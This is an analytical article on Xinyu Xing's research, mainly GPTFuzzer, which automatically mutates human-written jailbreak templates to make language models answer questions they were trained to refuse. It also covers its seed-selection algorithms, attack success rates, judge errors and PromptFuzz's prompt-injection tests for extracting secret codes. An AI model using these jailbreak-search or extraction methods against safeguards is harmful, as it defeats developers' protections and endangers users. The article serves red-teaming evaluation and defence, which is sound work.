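# Xinyu Xing and the use of software fuzzing to test language models

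## Fuzzing, jailbreaks and Xing's earlier security research

Xinyu Xing is a computer scientist at Northwestern University who works on operating-system security, fuzzing and the security of machine learning. Fuzzing means testing a program by feeding it many generated inputs and watching for failures. In 2023 Xing and three co-authors applied the idea to large language models. *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes their tool, which automatically searches for prompts that make a model answer questions its developers trained it to refuse. They took the design from AFL, a widely used software fuzzer.

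### How a fuzzer works

Barton Miller and colleagues introduced fuzzing in 1990, when they fed random characters to Unix command-line programs to see which ones would crash. Pure randomness only goes so far. A program that opens image files will reject most random bytes at its first check, and the code behind that check never runs. AFL (short for American Fuzzy Lop) gets further by building on its own partial successes:

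1. It chooses a seed, which is an existing input, from a pool.
2. It mutates the seed, for instance by flipping or copying a few bytes, to make a new input.
3. It runs the program on the new input and records which parts of the code execute.
4. It keeps the new input if the program crashed or if the input reached code that no earlier input had reached. Otherwise it throws the input away and starts again.

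Most of AFL's power comes from step 4. Suppose one mutated image file passes the program's first check and fails the second. AFL keeps the file even though nothing crashed, and bases later mutations on it. After millions of runs, the pool holds inputs that reach deep into the program, even though the fuzzer was never given a description of the image format. Coverage is the share of a program's code that the tests have executed, and AFL treats growth in coverage as progress.

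A fuzzer also needs an oracle, a way to tell whether a test has revealed a failure. A crash detector is enough for many software bugs. Testers often add sanitizers, extra checks that turn silent memory errors into visible crashes.

Testing methods differ in how much the tester can see. In black-box testing the tester sees only inputs and outputs, while white-box testing also gives access to the internals, such as source code or, for a language model, the weights (the numbers it learned in training). AFL is between the two because it records which code runs but does not analyse the program in depth. Yu and colleagues class GPTFuzzer as black-box, so it has no equivalent of AFL's coverage measurements.

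### The terms that language models add

Red teaming means attacking a system on behalf of its owner or the public to find its weaknesses. Red teams testing language models often look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests its safety training should make it refuse. Yu and colleagues divide such a prompt into a question, which is the forbidden request, and a template, which is reusable text with a slot for any question. One good template can therefore work for many questions. People had been writing templates by hand, which takes skill and time and has to be redone when a developer updates the model.

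A language model doesn't crash when it refuses a question, so fuzzing it requires a different kind of oracle. This oracle is a classifier, called a judge, that labels whether the model's reply counts as a forbidden answer. An attack is usually measured by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of test questions for which the judge labels the reply as a forbidden answer.

### How dangerous is a bug?

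Much of Xing's software research before GPTFuzzer is about assessing how easily an attacker could exploit a known bug. Many software companies rank bugs this way because they rarely have the staff to fix them all. For the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, this assessment can take an expert a long time.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *FUZE*, asked whether a tool that made exploits easier to build could speed up decisions about which bugs deserve priority. If an analyst can produce a working exploit, the bug clearly does. They collected 15 kernel bugs of one type, in which the kernel goes on using memory it has already released. Public exploits that could get past a standard kernel protection already existed for five of these. With FUZE, the team produced exploits for those five and for five more, raising the number of distinct exploits from 5 to 19. Of the other five bugs,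 one could not occur on the 64-bit systems under test, and another turned out to be of a different type. Neither FUZE nor a search of public sources turned up an exploit for the last three. Wu and colleagues took this as a sign that these bugs could perhaps only crash the machine, or only help an attacker in combination with others, but not as proof that they were harmless.

FUZE assists an analyst and does not write exploits by itself. Xing presented it at a security conference that November as *Expediting Exploitability Assessment Through an Exploitation Facilitation Framework* (2018). In *KEPLER*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2019) built another tool for evaluating how serious bugs are, this time only for kernel bugs that let an attacker divert the order in which the kernel executes its code.

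When an automatic tester finds a kernel bug, it reports the resulting error, and analysts use that error to guess how dangerous the bug is. But the same bug can produce a different error when the kernel reaches it by another route. *GREBE* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2022) used fuzzing to trigger each of 60 real kernel bugs in as many ways as possible. It found at least two further kinds of error per bug on average, and 26 of the bugs had more potential for exploitation than the original report suggested. Some kernel vendors had not yet applied the patches for bugs that analysts had misjudged, and did so quickly once the team told them.

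Wrongly judging a bug to be minor can leave users exposed even after developers have fixed it. *Towards Understanding and Reducing Exploitability of Linux Kernel Bugs* (Lin, 2023), a doctoral thesis by GREBE's first author, describes a bug that stayed in the kernel for more than six years. Developers fixed it without much attention because it looked minor, and Linux distributions left it in their own versions for another year, until further work showed that attackers could exploit it. Lin, a student of Xing's, had already made the general point to a hacker audience in a 2021 talk, *Your Trash Kernel Bug, My Precious 0-day*.

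GREBE also differs from AFL in its goal. Ordinary kernel fuzzers try to cover as much code as they can, while GREBE concentrates on the code around one known fault and looks for new behaviour there. This matters for the later work because it meant that by 2022 Xing's group had experience of fuzzing with a goal other than coverage. The group had also worked on conventional fuzzers, including PTrix (2019), which uses hardware support to fuzz commercial programs in their compiled form.

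### Two lines of research in parallel

Xing published on both software security and AI security before turning to language models. dblp, a standard computer science bibliography, lists three papers from 2016 under *Xinyu Xing 0001* on neural networks that resist attack, two years before FUZE. That same year, Xing also co-wrote a paper on tracing memory errors from the record a crashed program leaves behind. The AI research continued alongside the kernel papers, with attack-resistant networks for detecting malware in 2017, a method for finding backdoors hidden in AI systems in 2019, and work on training one game-playing program to defeat another in 2021.

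Between 2011 and 2013, around the start of a doctorate at Georgia Tech, Xing also co-wrote several papers on detecting obscene content and misbehaving users in video chat. That task is quite different from judging a chatbot's replies, but both involve classifying unwanted content.

A peer-reviewed version of GPTFuzzer followed in 2024 under the name LLM-Fuzzer. The bibliography *Xinyu Xing* lists at least 113 papers through September 2025. They include PromptFuzz (2024), which uses fuzzing to test for prompt injection (planting hostile instructions in text that a model processes), and a 2025 paper on weaknesses in how models refuse requests. Over the same period, Xing also worked on PatchAgent, a program that repairs software bugs.

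### AI in the service of bug hunting

Xing's group has also applied AI methods to fuzzing. BandFuzz, which the group and its collaborators presented in 2024, runs several fuzzing strategies and uses reinforcement learning (learning from rewards by trial and error) to decide which to use next. According to Northwestern Engineering's *Pioneering an AI-driven Approach to Cybersecurity Analysis*, it chooses based on how well each strategy is currently doing, whereas older tools follow fixed rules or human experience. BandFuzz won the fuzzing competition at SBFT 2024, a software testing workshop held in Lisbon that April.

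Xing told the university's news service that BandFuzz marked "a new direction away from traditional fuzzing research" and offered "tangible evidence that AI can facilitate automatic bug hunting and fixing". The competition result supports the second claim, at least for bug hunting, but the first is too strong. *Deep Reinforcement Fuzzing* (2018) had formulated fuzzing as a reinforcement learning problem and reported better results than random fuzzing. Yu and colleagues had themselves noted in 2023 that several recent fuzzers choose seeds with bandit algorithms, which divide a limited number of trials among options of unknown value. Collaborative fuzzing, in which several fuzzers share their results, also had precedents. BandFuzz looks more like a successful combination of existing ideas. *CAROL* (2026), a study of how to schedule fuzzers, cites both papers on it.

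Xing and a Northwestern colleague, Yan Chen, led a team called 42-b3yond-6ug in the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, for systems that find and repair software vulnerabilities without human help. The team was one of seven, out of 42, to reach the final. In *Safeguarding Critical Software Infrastructure through Novel AI Systems*, a Northwestern Engineering article on the semifinal, Xing called the full use of AI for finding and patching vulnerabilities "a ground-breaking endeavor" and said that AI techniques "can significantly boost the capability of cybersecurity systems".

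These statements are about using AI to secure software. Xing has said little in public about the safety of AI itself, and the statements are not evidence of optimism about it.

The team finished sixth of seven in August 2025, with 105.03 points against 392.76 for the winner, Team Atlanta, according to the scoreboard Carney presented in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. It scored 70.37 for finding vulnerabilities, second only to Team Atlanta's 79.71, and had the highest score for assessing whether reported bugs were real. But for patches, which carried more weight, it scored 14.22 against Team Atlanta's 171.10. In *SoK*, an analysis of the final, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) attribute the low patch score to a bug in the team's system for submitting patches.

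The team lost those points despite following advice from Xing, its mentor, to put testing and stability first. In *Two-year Recap*, a core member who blogs as lkmidas recalls that Xing also argued for methods the team already knew would work, while some members wanted to try something newer. The resulting system, BugBuster, relied on conventional fuzzing to find bugs and used language models to draft patches and do supporting jobs such as writing seeds. The team had not believed that a system built mainly around language models could be effective, and lkmidas concedes that they were "proven very wrong on this".

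How wrong this was depends on which scores are used. Two teams that put language models first, Theori and All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain, finished third and fourth overall, but both scored lower than BugBuster for finding bugs. However, some systems stopped working partway through, which distorts the comparison. Zhang and colleagues regard the results on Java programs as a fairer guide, because nearly all of those tasks came early, while most systems were still running. Theori found the most bugs in those programs, and BugBuster came well behind. Zhang and colleagues also ran ordinary parallel fuzzing on the contest's 63 planted vulnerabilities. It found 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs have to satisfy more complicated rules of meaning. The finalists found 22 that it had missed, an advantage Zhang and colleagues attribute largely to language models.

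Still, the same analysis gives Xing's advice considerable support. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that only applied standard techniques reliably would have placed in the top three. These findings reflect the models of mid-2025, so they are weak evidence of how the two approaches would compare today. The team has continued its work since the final, and Woeste, in *Hack to the Future*, credits its system with finding twelve vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and related components and ten in other software.

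### How much of this background went into GPTFuzzer?

Software fuzzing clearly shaped GPTFuzzer. Yu and colleagues name AFL as their inspiration, say that their tool follows the steps of the general fuzzing process, and borrow their seed-selection methods from existing fuzzers.

It is harder to establish whether Xing's own earlier projects shaped GPTFuzzer. GPTFuzzer varies the wording of known templates, much as GREBE varies the circumstances of a known bug to see what else the bug can do. Yu and colleagues motivate the work with a template that stopped working after OpenAI updated ChatGPT, but worked again once they altered it. A kernel researcher would recognise this as an incomplete patch problem, and Xing co-wrote KLAUS, a paper on evaluating Linux patches that appeared in the same year. But this connection is an inference from the papers, and AFL is so well known that a team with no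 background in kernels could also have started from it.

Jiahao Yu, the first author of GPTFuzzer, also worked on BandFuzz, but BandFuzz appeared a year later, so the connection can't show that it influenced GPTFuzzer. The earlier paper by Jiahao Yu and Xing in dblp is about explaining the decisions of reinforcement learning systems in security, so Yu may well have come to fuzzing from machine learning. Zheng Yu, the third author, has worked with Xing on protecting computer memory and belonged to the AI Cyber Challenge team. Xingwei Lin, the second author, was at the Chinese technology company Ant Group, where Jiahao Yu did part of the work as an intern.

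Xing is listed last on the GPTFuzzer paper. In computer security, the last author is usually the supervisor, and the first author has usually done most of the work. If that is true here, Xing probably did more to direct the project than to carry it out day to day, and it would be fairer to credit GPTFuzzer to Xing's group and Ant Group than to Xing alone.

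## How GPTFuzzer searches for jailbreaks

GPTFuzzer keeps the shape of AFL's loop and replaces most of its parts. Yu and colleagues began with 77 templates that people had written by hand and shared online. They chose only templates with a slot that could take any question. If a template needed several rounds of conversation, they reworked it to fit into one message. One cycle goes like this:

1. The fuzzer selects a template from the pool as its seed.
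2. A language model rewrites it into a new template.
3. The fuzzer puts a forbidden question into the slot and sends the result to the target model.
4. The judge, a small classifier that the team trained on hand-labelled replies, decides whether the reply is a forbidden answer.
5. If it is, the new template joins the pool. If not, the fuzzer throws it away.

The fuzzer can also try each new template on many questions at once. The template's reward is then the share of those questions that the target answers, and the fuzzer adds the template to the pool if that share is above zero.

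GPTFuzzer lacks AFL's coverage measurements, so in step 5 it discards near misses along with complete failures. When it attacks a single question, every reward is zero until the first success, which ends the search. If each question starts with a fresh pool, as the published descriptions suggest, every successful template in this mode is one rewrite away from one written by a person. This inference from the algorithm implies that the selection method described below can help only when the fuzzer works on many questions together.

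### Rewriting the templates

AFL's random byte changes work well on an image file because one altered value can send the program down a different branch of its code. The same change to a paragraph of English mostly produces typos, and enough of them produce nonsense. A jailbreak template usually depends on its meaning, such as a story or a role for the model to play, and garbled text loses that. GPTFuzzer therefore has GPT-3.5 do the rewriting, using one of five mutation operators picked at random:

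- Generate writes a new template in a similar style with different content.
- Crossover merges two templates.
- Expand adds text at the beginning.
- Shorten condenses the template.
- Rephrase rewords it and keeps the meaning.

The rewriting model samples its output with some randomness, so the same operator can turn the same seed into many different templates.

The list of operators partly reflects what an inexpensive model could do in 2023. Expand adds text only at the beginning because GPT-3.5 was bad at inserting it anywhere else. When Yu and colleagues rated rewrites by hand from 0 to 3, GPT-3.5 averaged 2.60 for adding text at the front and 0.23 for inserting it within the template. GPT-4 scored 1.96 on insertion but took almost three times as long over the whole set of rewrites.

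### Choosing which template to rewrite

The simplest ways to select a seed are to pick at random or to take turns. Neither makes any use of past results. A common alternative in recent fuzzers is a bandit method called UCB (upper confidence bound), which gives each seed a score and picks the highest:

score = r + c·√(2 ln N / (n + 1))

Here r is the seed's average reward so far, n is the number of times the fuzzer has chosen it, and N is the total number of cycles. The first term favours seeds that have done well. The second favours seeds that the fuzzer has rarely tried, and the constant c sets how much this counts. Suppose the fuzzer has run 100 cycles and has to choose between two seeds:

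| Seed | Average reward (r) | Times chosen (n) | Score at c = 0.5 | Score at c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 40 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 1.18 | 0.48 |

At c = 0.5 the fuzzer picks B, even though A has done twice as well, because it has barely tried B. At c = 0.1 it picks A. The 2023 paper gives no value for c. The version of the algorithm in PyRIT, Microsoft's toolkit for red teaming AI systems, defaults to 0.5. *LLM-Fuzzer* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) leaves c out of the formula, which is roughly like setting it to 1 and favours little-tried seeds even more.

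UCB can still concentrate on one early success and its descendants. To spread the search more widely, the team designed MCTS-Explore, a variant of Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). MCTS explores a branching set of options and spends more effort on branches that have produced good results. This idea also came from software testing, where Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2021) had already applied tree search to fuzzing in *Evolutionary Mutation-based Fuzzing as Monte Carlo Tree Search*.

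In GPTFuzzer's tree, the original templates are children of a common root, and each new template that joins the pool is a child of the one it came from. To select a seed, the fuzzer starts at the root, moves to the child with the highest score, then to that child's highest-scoring child, and so on. Standard MCTS stops only when it reaches a template with no children, so a template can no longer be selected once it has produced a successful descendant, however good it is. MCTS-Explore adds a chance p of stopping early at each step, which lets the fuzzer return to older templates. With p = 0.1, the value in the 2024 version, a walk heading for a template five levels down reaches it about 66% of the time and otherwise stops at one of its ancestors.

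MCTS-Explore also discourages long chains of descent. When a new template succeeds, the fuzzer credits every template on the path that led to it with

max(reward − α·path length, β)

With α = 0.1 and β = 0.2, a reward of 0.9 becomes 0.6 on a path of length 3. On a path of length 8, the subtraction would leave 0.1, so the credit is raised to the minimum of 0.2.

Because of that minimum, the formula gives weak and middling templates the same reward. The path includes the root, so its length is always at least 2, and a new template that gets 40 of 100 questions answered receives 0.2, the same as one that gets a single question answered. This may not matter much in practice, because Yu and colleagues found performance fairly stable for values of α from 0.1 to 0.5. At α = 0.5, the printed formula would give every success the minimum reward, so either the size of the reward makes little difference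 or the program calculates it differently from the paper.

Shen et al. (2026) criticise MCTS-Explore in *TEMPLATEFUZZ* for adding every successful mutation to the tree, which makes the tree grow quickly and the search repeat itself.

### Results from 2023

The hardest of the three targets in 2023 was Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model from Meta with extensive safety training. The 77 human-written templates got it to answer 54 of 100 test questions between them, and the best single template managed 20. Yu and colleagues then attacked the 46 remaining questions one at a time, with a limit of 500 queries each. In a separate test, they spent 50,000 queries looking for templates that would work across all 100 questions. They ran both tests with four different starting pools:

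| Starting seeds | Resistant questions solved (of 46) | Average queries | ASR of best template | ASR of best five together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 | 43 | 178 | 60% | 87% |
| Those that had worked at least once | 45 | 106 | 47% | 90% |
| The five best | 46 | 22 | 57% | 96% |
| Those that had never worked | 21 | 359 | 53% | 93% |

When the fuzzer had only 500 queries, its results depended heavily on the seeds. Starting from the five best templates, it succeeded on all 46 questions in an average of 22 queries. Starting from the 47 templates that had never worked on Llama-2, it still succeeded on 21 questions. Yu and colleagues suggest that Meta may have trained the model against some of these templates, and that the underlying trick still worked when reworded. The revived ChatGPT template that motivated their work fits this explanation.

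With the larger budget, the choice of seeds mattered much less. Even when it started from the failed templates, GPTFuzzer eventually produced a set of five templates that together covered 93% of the questions. The 2023 results appear to come from single runs, so small differences between the rows mean little.

GPTFuzzer had little room to improve on human-written templates against ChatGPT. The best one already had an ASR of 99%, and the best five together reached 100%. OpenAI's updates had reduced the number of templates that worked for the average question from about 52 of 77 on the March 2023 version to 22 on the June version, but every question still had at least one that worked. An attacker targeting ChatGPT at the time had little need for a fuzzer, so Llama-2 is the more informative test.

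### The 2024 version

The team made the test harder for LLM-Fuzzer by sampling questions until they had 100 that none of the 77 templates could get answered on either Llama-2-7B-Chat or a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5. They ran each experiment five times. With up to 500 queries per question, the fuzzer got answers to an average of 90 questions on Llama-2, using about 345 queries per question, and about 97 on GPT-3.5, using about 225. Yu and colleagues put the cost of a successful template at about six cents for Llama-2 and five for GPT-3.5.

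The seeds scored 0% in this comparison because the team had chosen questions on which they failed. The rise from 0% to 90% shows that rewritten templates can succeed where the originals failed, but it overstates their advantage on an ordinary set of questions. Overall performance on Llama-2 hardly changed between the two versions. The best template in 2024 had an ASR of 58%, down from 60% a year earlier, and the best five together reached 85%, down from 87%.

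Those figures for the best template are probably a little high. A budget of 50,000 queries is enough to test 500 templates on 100 questions each, and the team reported the top score on those same questions. The highest of 500 scores is likely to be partly due to luck. Both papers use new questions only in a separate experiment on whether templates transfer to other models.

Other researchers have since rerun GPTFuzzer as a baseline for their own methods. In *Stand on The Shoulders of Giants* (2025), it succeeded on 54% of 110 questions on Llama-2-7B and 86% on GPT-3.5. GPT-4-Turbo judged the replies, and only those with the maximum harm score counted as successes. The questions and the judge differed from those in the original test, so the lower figures don't refute the original ones, but they show how much the result depends on the set-up.

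All of these results are now dated. In *PandaGuard* (2025), Shen, Zhao and colleagues tested 49 models against 19 attack methods. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 had overall attack success rates below 3% even without extra defences, although one hand-written template still averaged 15% across the models. By 2026, fixed ways of disguising a request had almost stopped working on Anthropic's models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) records about 50,000 such attempts on each model, with success rates of 0.17% on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. Attacks that adapted to the model's replies succeeded more often on both.

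Those last percentages are the share of attempts that succeeded, however, while GPTFuzzer's are the share of questions for which it found a jailbreak. LLM-Fuzzer's success rate per attempt on Llama-2 was also only about 0.25%. An attacker who keeps trying can still get answers to most questions even when very few attempts succeed.

### Which parts of the design matter?

Yu and colleagues tested the design by replacing one part at a time and repeating the search for templates that work across all 100 questions on Llama-2. They conclude that their design is the best of all the potential options. The evidence is strong for some parts and weak for others.

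Seed selection clearly affects the results. The best template reached 58% with the full method, 34% when the fuzzer chose seeds at random and 29% when it cycled through them in order. Most of that gain comes from using feedback to choose seeds, since plain UCB reached 54% and standard MCTS 50%. The team's own contribution, MCTS-Explore, added only 4 points over plain UCB, which other fuzzers already used.

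It is hard to tell whether the 4-point difference is real. The full method's result had a standard deviation of 3 points over five runs, and the paper gives no standard deviation for the variants. If their results varied about as much, a gap of less than 4 points could easily be chance.

The same problem affects the results for the mutation operators. Removing Expand lowered the score by 6 points and removing Crossover lowered it by 5, which are probably real effects. Removing Generate lowered it by 3, and removing either Shorten or Rephrase lowered it by only 2. All five removals lowered the score, but each comparison uses the same result for the full method, so one lucky set of runs for the full method would also produce that pattern.

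The 2023 version had instead tested the operators by using only one at a time, which reduced performance far more. The best template's ASR fell from 60% to 47% with Crossover alone and to 23% with Shorten alone. Together, the two tests suggest that the fuzzer needs a variety of rewrites but could do without some of the five operators. Crossover and Expand each accounted for about a quarter of the templates generated in 2023. Yu and colleagues speculated that longer templates might be better at getting past safety training, but left that for others to test.

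### Limits that the team acknowledged

The first limitation listed in the 2023 paper is GPTFuzzer's dependence on human-written seeds. Even the Generate operator produced templates similar in wording and structure to the ones they came from, so the fuzzer was unlikely to discover a new kind of attack. A year later, the team argued that success on questions where every seed had failed showed "minimal dependency" on human templates. That result shows that the fuzzer can succeed with seeds that don't work unmodified, but every template it produced still derived from the 77 human-written seeds, and earlier results had shown that it was much faster with good seeds.

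Work by other researchers supports the earlier, more cautious view. *Stand on The Shoulders of Giants* reports that GPTFuzzer solved more questions with fewer queries when its 77 seeds were replaced with 48 templates from its past successes. *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (2024), a comparison of 17 attack methods, also classes GPTFuzzer as dependent on its seeds. Prompts generated from the same seeds share patterns, so even light defences can stop them.

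Yu and colleagues named two further weaknesses that would help a defender. GPTFuzzer rewrites the template but not the forbidden question, so a keyword filter could catch some prompts. It also sends many queries, and a provider may block an account that sends them too quickly. Attacking a commercial service therefore involves more than paying the low price per question. The team proposed rewriting the questions as well, and reusing successful templates instead of starting from scratch each time.

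### Disclosure and release

Before publishing, the team reported its findings to the companies behind the commercial models. The team released the code and the judge publicly but restricted the jailbreak templates to researchers with verified educational email addresses.

They argued in 2023 that publication added little risk because human-written templates were already so effective. Their results support this for ChatGPT, where the best of those templates had an ASR of 99%, but less so for Llama-2, where GPTFuzzer tripled the ASR of the best human-written template. Restricting the templates gave limited protection, mainly against immediate copying, because anyone with the code, some seeds and a few dollars could generate more.

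## How a jailbreak differs from a software bug, and what that means for testing

Fuzzing can be adapted to language models fairly easily, but testers can conclude less from the results. Developers can usually detect a software crash, replay it, trace it to a fault and fix it, but each of these steps is less certain for a jailbreak.

### Recognising a failure

Nobody has to interpret a crash, but a judge needs a definition of a forbidden answer. Yu and colleagues sort replies into four classes:

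- Full refusal: the model declines the request.
- Partial refusal: the model plays the role that the template assigns but withholds the forbidden content.
- Partial compliance: the model gives the content along with a warning.
- Full compliance: the model gives the content without any warning.

Both kinds of compliance count as jailbreaks. To train the judge, the team put 100 questions into each of the 77 templates, sent them to ChatGPT and labelled the 7,700 replies by hand. This took four researchers about three days, and Yu and colleagues say they voted on unclear cases. They then trained RoBERTa, a small language model suited to classifying text, on the replies to 80 of the questions. The replies to the other 20 served as a test:

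| Judge | Accuracy | Forbidden answers caught | Harmless answers wrongly flagged | Time for 1,540 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 96.2% | 94.1% | 2.7% | 37 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 92.0% | 92.5% | 8.2% | 1 hour 27 minutes |
| GPT-3.5 | 87.8% | 87.8% | 12.3% | 9 minutes |
| Keyword rules | 71.0% | 34.3% | 8.8% | under 1 second |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 67.6% | 12.7% | 3.3% | 4 minutes |

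RoBERTa was the most accurate judge, and it was fast enough to run inside a fuzzer. But the test was easy because only the questions were new, while the training and test replies came from the same model and the same 77 templates. During fuzzing, RoBERTa classifies replies to rewritten templates, and those replies often come from a different model, such as Llama-2, so its accuracy could be better or worse.

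It can also be unclear whether a question deserves a refusal. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) point out that no definition of harm is valid everywhere, and that a popular test set includes questions about drugs that are illegal only in some countries. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined ten of another study's supposedly forbidden questions about political activities. They found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A model that answers the acceptable questions gets a worse safety score even though it is behaving as its developer intended.

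### Searching against a judge that makes mistakes

A small error rate matters more in a fuzzer than in ordinary classification, because the fuzzer sends many prompts and keeps whatever the judge flags. Suppose a model gives 500 harmless replies and the judge has a 2.7% chance of wrongly flagging each one. The chance that it flags none of them is 0.973^500, or about one in a million. On average, the first false success would come after about 37 queries. If GPTFuzzer were attacking a single question, it would stop at that false success and record a jailbreak.

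The published results show that the judge did much better than this on Llama-2. In the run that started from templates that had never worked, 25 of the 46 questions were still unsolved after 500 queries each. If f is the chance that the judge flags a reply, rightly or wrongly, then:

(1 − f)^500 = 25/46, which gives f ≈ 0.12%

The false-positive rate in that run was at most about 0.12%, which is what it would be if every alarm were false. Sampling error could raise this to about 0.2%. The calculation assumes that replies are independent and that the rate is the same for every question. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true, since related templates draw similar replies and the judge probably makes more errors on some questions than others. Those questions would tend to be among the 21 that the fuzzer "solved", so the true average could be somewhat higher. The rate may be low because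 Llama-2 mostly refused outright, which is easier to recognise than a partial refusal.

Even if the judge's false-positive rate was 0.12%, false alarms could account for all 21 successes. The evidence is better for the run that started from the five best templates, which had 46 successes at an average of 22 queries each, so the judge flagged about 4.5% of replies. Only about one of those 46 successes would be false at a false-positive rate of 0.12%, but more than half would be at 2.7%. Reading the 46 replies would show how many were real successes.

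Judge errors affect the search for widely usable templates differently. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the attack success rate that a judge will report on average:

reported ASR = (share of forbidden answers caught × true ASR) + (share of harmless answers flagged × (1 − true ASR))

With the error rates from the RoBERTa test, a reported ASR of 60% corresponds to a true rate of about 63%, so the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. The search is more vulnerable to false positives, because one flagged reply in 100 is enough to add a template to the pool. A useless template has a 94% chance of being added at a false-positive rate of 2.7%, and an 11% chance at a rate of 0.12%.

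The same formula shows why comparisons between models can mislead. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two models that each give forbidden answers half the time, and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. If the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each model, it can report an ASR of 46% for one and 60% for the other.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) suggests that such errors are common. The researchers obtained human labels for 6,642 replies that one judge had already flagged as harmful. Four other judges did little better than chance on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. In one comparison, an attack that resubmits a request thousands of times with random changes to its characters appeared to be the strongest, but it was the weakest after correction for false alarms. The share of flagged replies that were really harmful is unclear, because the paper's counts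 imply 22% but it states 78%.

The audit excluded every reply that the first judge labelled safe, and most of those were probably plain refusals that any judge would recognise. A judge could therefore be 96% accurate overall and still do badly on this sample. But accuracy on flagged replies matters most, because a fuzzer reports them as successes. The audit found that using several judges together didn't solve the problem, since they often made the same mistakes, but collecting several flagged replies per question did help. It did not cover GPTFuzzer or its judge, but GPTFuzzer could collect several flagged replies by continuing after its first success.

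Some attacks on language models are easier to check. In *PROMPTFUZZ*, Yu, Shao and colleagues (2024) adapted the fuzzing loop to prompt injection. They tested GPT-3.5 with 300 sets of defensive instructions written by players of an online game. The attacker had to extract a secret access code in half of the tests and make the model output a set phrase in the other half. The oracle checks whether the code or phrase appears in the reply. This check can be wrong, for instance if a model repeats the phrase while refusing to obey, but a leaked code is almost as definite as a crash. The preprint doesn't list Xing as an author, although a bibliography of Xing's work includes it.

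### What does an unsuccessful search show?

AFL uses code coverage to guide its search, and testers can also use it to see which code the tests never reached. GPTFuzzer has no substitute for this second use, so when it finds no jailbreaks, the tester can't tell how much it left unexplored. Measuring code coverage wouldn't help much, because a language model runs essentially the same code whether it answers or refuses.

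GPTFuzzer found no jailbreaks against Llama-2 for 25 questions after 500 queries, but it found them for all 25 when it started from better templates. The first run did not show that Llama-2 reliably refuses those questions, and nothing in that run would have revealed that the search had missed something. The 2023 paper lists better coverage as an advantage of automation over manual testing, but it never measures how broad the search is.

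PromptFuzz reports a figure called coverage, but unlike coverage in software fuzzing, it is the share of defences that at least one prompt defeated. It reached 92.9% for extracting codes and 98.5% for forcing the phrase. This is a useful measure of success, but a low score could mean either strong defences or a poor search.

Code coverage also has limits, because a fuzzer can run a faulty line many times without triggering the fault. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) warn that coverage may correlate only weakly with finding bugs, and recommend counting bugs directly. Coverage does still identify code that never ran and is therefore untested, whereas jailbreak testers have no comparable way to identify what they have missed.

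The people who set up a test also limit what it can find. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, gave an automated attacker 45 versions of red-teaming instructions and tested the resulting attacks on five models. The attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. The difference may partly reflect other features of the instructions, since the examples came with the original texts. The researchers varied the type of harm by design, and it shifted the odds of success nearly as much as the choice of model did. They conclude that an exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed". GPTFuzzer has the same limitation, because it tests only the questions it is given.

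### Counting and reproducing failures

Software fuzzers often find the same bug many times. In one experiment, Klees and colleagues collected 57,142 crashing inputs that AFL had classed as distinct by comparing their coverage. They then applied the tested program's later patches one by one and found that nine patches together stopped all the crashes.

GPTFuzzer can likewise produce many successful templates that exploit the same weakness, but there are no separate patches to group them by. GPTFuzzer instead counts the questions that a template or set of templates gets the model to answer. This count is a reasonable measure of what an attacker could achieve, but it doesn't show how many weaknesses the developer has to fix.

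Jailbreaks are also harder to reproduce than software bugs. An input that crashes a program will usually crash it again, although timing and other sources of randomness sometimes prevent this. Language models normally sample their replies, so the same prompt can fail once and succeed the next time. Reporting a jailbreak's probability of success is therefore more informative than reporting that it works.

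A prompt that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because, in a published comparison, one attack had that many attempts per question, while GCG, an attack that uses the model's weights, had one. The first attack scored 89% and GCG scored 31%, but with such different numbers of attempts, we can't tell from these scores which was more effective.

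They also asked Llama-2-7B-Chat 160 supposedly forbidden questions without any jailbreak, 50 times each, with the randomness of its replies turned up. It answered 83% of the questions at least once, according to their judge. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, though with a different judge. The questions came from the set with the doubtful political items, so getting answers to many of them may have been easy. Even so, the result suggests adding a control that GPTFuzzer's published baselines lack, which is to send the plain question, or an unchanged template, as many times as the fuzzer sends new templates. Comparisons between versions of GPTFuzzer are more reliable because each version had the same number of queries.

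### How precise are the success rates?

Poor statistics are an old problem in fuzzing research. Klees and colleagues found flaws in all 32 evaluations they reviewed. In one of their own experiments, they compared one run each of AFL and a newer fuzzer, which found about 1,200 and 800 crashing inputs respectively. Over 30 runs, the medians were about 400 for AFL and 1,250 for the newer fuzzer, which reversed the ranking. Six years later, Schloegel, Bars and colleagues reviewed 150 papers in *SoK: Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing* (2024) and found that 63% used no statistical test and 73% gave no measure of uncertainty. LLM-Fuzzer's evaluation, with five runs and standard deviations, is better than usual.

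Repeated runs don't remove the uncertainty from using only 100 questions. Beyer and colleagues calculate that 75 successes on 150 questions are compatible with a true rate from 42% to 58%. By the same method, GPTFuzzer's 60% success rate on 100 questions is compatible with a true rate of roughly 50% to 70% on similar new questions, even if the judge made no errors and luck played no part in choosing the best template.

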